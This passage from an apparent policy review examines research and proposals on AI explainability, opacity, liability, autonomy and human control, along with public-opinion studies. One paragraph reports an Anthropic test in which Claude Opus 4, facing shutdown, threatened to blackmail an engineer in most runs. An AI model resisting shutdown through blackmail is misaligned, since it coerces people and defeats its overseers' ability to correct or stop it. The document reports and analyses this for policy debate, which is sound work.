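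Rao also treats the model as fixed, although a law can influence which model a company uses. Suppose a regulator requires a one-page guide that correctly predicts 99% of a lender's decisions. A points table would easily meet this requirement, but a deep network might not. In Rao's framework, a rule is uniformly applicable only if every model in the field can satisfy it, so the regulator may require only what the least explainable model on the market can satisfy. Regulators don't set exhaust limits according to what the dirtiest engine can meet. If the network fails the requirement, lenders can't use it for that job, but they can still use the table.

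Rao's main result for regulators is a trilemma: no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Rao argues that the error grows to a significant size as models become more complex, but the theorem behind the proof doesn't show this. It guarantees only that an explanation will be wrong on at least one input, by at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If a model gives risk scores in steps of 0.001, the guaranteed error is 0.001 for one applicant, whether the model has a thousand weights or a trillion. For yes-or-no decisions, the theorem guarantees only one wrongly explained case. Regulators may still face a conflict between capability and explanation, but they would have to measure it.

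The policy options Rao derives from the trilemma are reasonable even without it. Regulators can restrict some uses to models simple enough to explain, accept explanations with a stated amount of error, or stop expecting people to understand the model and look for other safeguards. Rao also recommends writing requirements for a particular purpose and specifying the relevant inputs, the tolerable error and the acceptable kind of explanation. For mortgages, a regulator might ask for a points table that predicts the model's decision for 99% of applicants near the cut-off. A company can test whether it meets that requirement, which it can't do with a demand for "explainable AI".

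According to another theorem, the best system of rules sets lower error limits for riskier uses. Most regulators would agree, but its proof starts from the premise that riskier uses need stricter guarantees, which is nearly the same as the conclusion.

### Planning for incomplete explanations

Suzuki and Wang argue, based on their proof, that governments and companies should design AI governance to assume that explanations are never completely faithful. They also argue that researchers should aim to explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

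This is good advice for a general chatbot but too broad as a rule about all AI, because the proof implies little about simple answers such as a yes-or-no loan decision. Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that they consider only completely faithful explanations, so their theorem doesn't rule out an explanation that is right 99.9% of the time or set a minimum length for one.

At one point the paper moves from calling explanations "incomplete" to assuming that they "will continue to be unfaithful", which is a much stronger claim. A road map that leaves out footpaths is incomplete, but drivers can still rely on it. An unfaithful map that puts a bridge in the wrong place would mislead them, and the mapmaker could have avoided that error. If regulators accepted the stronger claim, a company could defend a misleading explanation by saying that every explanation has flaws. Regulators would do better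 to ask which errors an explanation makes and whether anyone affected would care about them.

### New rules for authorship, liability and power

Some legal scholars want to change the law because of these properties. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts from the premise that modern agents are stochastic (partly random), dynamic (they respond to the earlier conversation) and adaptive (they pick up a user's preferences).

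Suppose a scholar asks a research agent for a report. The agent chooses sources and a structure, the scholar responds, and the agent revises. After many rounds, nobody can say which ideas came from whom. Mukherjee and Chang call this "unmappability". They propose that where the origins remain unclear after reasonable efforts to record them, the law should no longer separate the human and machine contributions. Copyright would go to the person who directed the work. In liability cases, no-fault schemes would replace attempts to trace who caused the harm.

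This argument depends very little on randomness. Mukherjee and Chang describe image generators, whose output depends on random noise, as systems where the roles of person and machine remain clear. An agent that always gave the same response to the same conversation would still mix its suggestions with the user's. Two human co-authors might also disagree about whose idea something was, even if they had kept a perfect transcript.

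The adaptation that Mukherjee and Chang describe is also partly a design choice. An agent that follows a user's preferences usually does so because the earlier conversation is in its prompt, and software can save that text. If the server produces the same output whenever it gets the same input, an investigator could delete one of the user's suggestions, run the agent again and see whether the idea still appears. Mukherjee and Chang argue that a log can't capture where an idea originated or separate the user's intent from the agent's execution. That is a fair reply for creative work, where one changed sentence can alter everything after it, but it is less convincing for an accident, where the court mostly needs to know what the system did and who let it do so.

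Two copyright decisions on AI-generated images suggest that the legal test matters at least as much as the technology, because the two authorities assessed human effort differently. The US Copyright Office refused to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, whose creator said he had used 624 prompts, because the human and machine contributions were inseparable. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in another image because of the plaintiff's detailed prompts and adjustments.

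Liability without fault may still be a good policy, because it helps victims who can't find out what went wrong, including when a company has withheld the evidence. But when a company chooses to withhold evidence, a court can also hold that against it. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court presumes that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to produce. A separate provision helps claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Because the directive deals with secrecy and complexity separately, it doesn't have to assume that all AI is opaque.

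In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose that policymakers treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that categories such as "product" and "platform" no longer fit these systems because of their scale, opacity and adaptivity, and that the systems already screen job applicants and determine loan approvals with little human involvement. They stress that calling the systems actors describes how they function and doesn't make them persons.

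The examples don't establish that the software is a separate actor. Software screens job applicants because an employer has decided to let it, and the employer could give the task back to a person at any time. The argument is stronger for combined effects. If thousands of employers use the same few models, the models may shape a labour market in a way that no single employer chose. Competition law and rules for model makers could address that without treating the software as an actor alongside the state. The proposal might also encourage people to blame the software when they should blame the employer, though experiments would have to test this.

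### Objections to the black box

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that the AI industry benefits from confusion between what nobody can know and what companies keep secret. Salvaggio accepts that researchers don't fully understand how a network's weights produce its output. But the hidden instructions a company gives its model, the training data and the rules for filtering text are design decisions that the company can disclose. For example, Salvaggio attributes the distinctive character of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to a line of plain English in its hidden instructions telling it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary.

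The distinction is sound, and it means a regulator can require a company to publish its instructions to the model and describe its data without waiting for progress in interpretability. The nH Predict lawsuit depended largely on information of this kind.

Salvaggio is less convincing about how much disclosure would explain. In a test by Anthropic, the model Claude Opus 4 played an office assistant who learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened blackmail in 84% of the runs. Salvaggio considers this unsurprising, because the prompt set up the story and the model produced text to fit. But the prompt doesn't explain why the model threatened blackmail in those runs and not in the other 16%, or show whether it would do the same in a real office. Those questions concern the model's internal workings, which are hard to interpret. An agent with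 access to real email accounts can also do harm even if its output isn't considered a decision.

LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies for AI, including the black box, and what each leads policymakers to notice. Four of them relate to opacity and autonomy, and the last column of the table adds a rule that would suit each.

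| AI as | What the analogy emphasises | A rule that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| A black box | Opacity, limits to explanation, loss of control | Keep it out of decisions that need reasons |
| An autonomous system | Levels of autonomy, gaps in responsibility | Require a person's approval for some actions |
| An agent | Goals and incentives, conflicts with the people it serves | Monitor whose interests it serves |
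| A tool | Reliability and engineering | Test it like any other product |

According to the review, the term "black box" can also hide the human decisions behind a system and make the technology seem impossible to change. Metaphors have similar effects outside AI. People who call data "the new oil" tend to think about who owns and extracts it, while those who compare it to sunlight tend to think about sharing it. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and these comparisons have very different implications for whether the weapons are legal.

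Calling an AI system a "black box" implies that nobody can see inside it, which is either true or false for a given system and a given person. So the metaphor can be false, although according to LawAI's review a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose.

In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) argue that many of the features people use to define generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, reflect how developers currently build it or follow from its training. Examples include a particular network architecture and billions of weights. In their view, generative AI is distinctive because developers train it without a specific task in mind. The same model can rank job applicants or write a children's story, and these uses have different risks. They therefore recommend regulating uses and effects, and giving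 technical measures such as model size only a small role.

The case for regulating uses of AI rather than its technical properties holds for risks that depend on the use. A rule about hiring will still make sense after engineers change the architecture, while a rule about the number of weights may not. The case is weaker for dangers that come with the model itself, such as skill at breaking into computers, because the damage may already have happened by the time an inspector can see a harmful use.

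### Documents that treat autonomy as a choice

Some recent policy documents instead assume that people decide how much autonomy AI has. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires the models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than look for a way around the rules.

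This approach makes sense only if capable systems don't have to be autonomous. The draft also openly accepts that some tasks will remain unfinished as a trade-off. But it states an intention and doesn't show that it can be achieved. Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training when it was published, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A company that wants its models to stop when told would be wise to enforce the limits with separate software as well.

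On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027.

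Anyone who calls for keeping control of AI assumes that people have it now and could lose it. Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. On this view, autonomy is a choice today but might not be one later, which would be a reason to act early. The warning is a forecast, but the proposal doesn't depend entirely on it, because oversight and incident reports would be useful even if the tipping point never came.

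The compact would also have to define control. A country could claim that humans are in control if officials approve every action, if they can switch a system off, or if they only set its goals, but these allow the system very different levels of autonomy. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, so a binding definition may take time.

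### What people would give up for accuracy

Policymakers sometimes use public opinion to decide how much explanation to require of AI systems. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People valued interpretable AI across many uses and at different levels of autonomy and accuracy. They cared about it most when the stakes were high or a resource was scarce. But when told they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

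*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), by van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems, and the more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions. They favoured accuracy in the two medical cases, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanation at least as much. They thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and help others find bias. Thirty-six jurors are too few for their votes to be a good estimate of national opinion, but their reasons are informative.

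Both studies presented the trade-off between accuracy and explanation as a fact, so their results show only what people would give up if they had to choose. The juries had no option that was both the most accurate and fully explained, although Rudin's COMPAS example suggests that some criminal justice decisions don't require the trade-off. An official who cites these findings to justify buying an opaque system should first check whether a readable one would perform worse.

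The options a survey offers can change its apparent result considerably. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 people in Britain for *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). Only about one in ten agreed that making the most accurate decision was more important than giving an explanation. Almost a third said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, an option the juries didn't have. The survey asked about AI decisions in general, while the other studies described particular cases, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But a government could justify quite different rules depending on which study it quoted.

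### Whether descriptions change judgements

Several experiments show that the words people use for AI affect what others believe about it. Epstein, Levine and colleagues studied reactions to AI-generated art in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), after the auction house Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for about $432,000. Participants read a description that presented the AI as either a tool or an agent. The agent wording made the AI seem more human-like and led participants to assign less responsibility to the artist and more to the people who developed the technology.

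This supports the worry that calling software an actor can shift responsibility away from the person who used it. It is weaker evidence about insurers or employers, because the study concerned art and the participants had no real decision to make. Responsibility also shifted to other people, so the wording didn't clear everyone of blame.

The label given to a system can change how people see its properties. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues varied the term used for automated decision systems in two studies, with 397 and 622 participants. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. Complexity is closely related to opacity, so calling a simple scoring rule "AI" may make it seem harder to understand than it is.

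Attitudes also change outside experiments. *From Tools to Thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans over a year. The metaphors became 34% more human-like in that time, by the paper's measure. Their human-likeness, warmth and competence together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust in AI. This is a correlation, so people may trust AI because they think of it as a companion, or call it a companion because they already trust it.

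None of these studies tested support for regulation. As evidence of an effect on policy, LawAI's review cites a 2011 experiment about crime. People who read a description of crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read a description of it as a "virus", although policing was the more popular answer in both groups. In 2014, Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment with some changes and found no effect of the metaphor.

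Salvaggio and Maas may well be right that essentialist descriptions lead to worse rules, but they argue from examples, and the experiments here don't measure this effect. A direct test would tell some people that opacity is inherent in AI and others that it is a design choice, then compare the laws they support. The closest study of actual lawmakers is *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), in which Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. The legislators engaged with stories at least as much as with expert information, but engagement meant responses such as clicking on links, which is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote.
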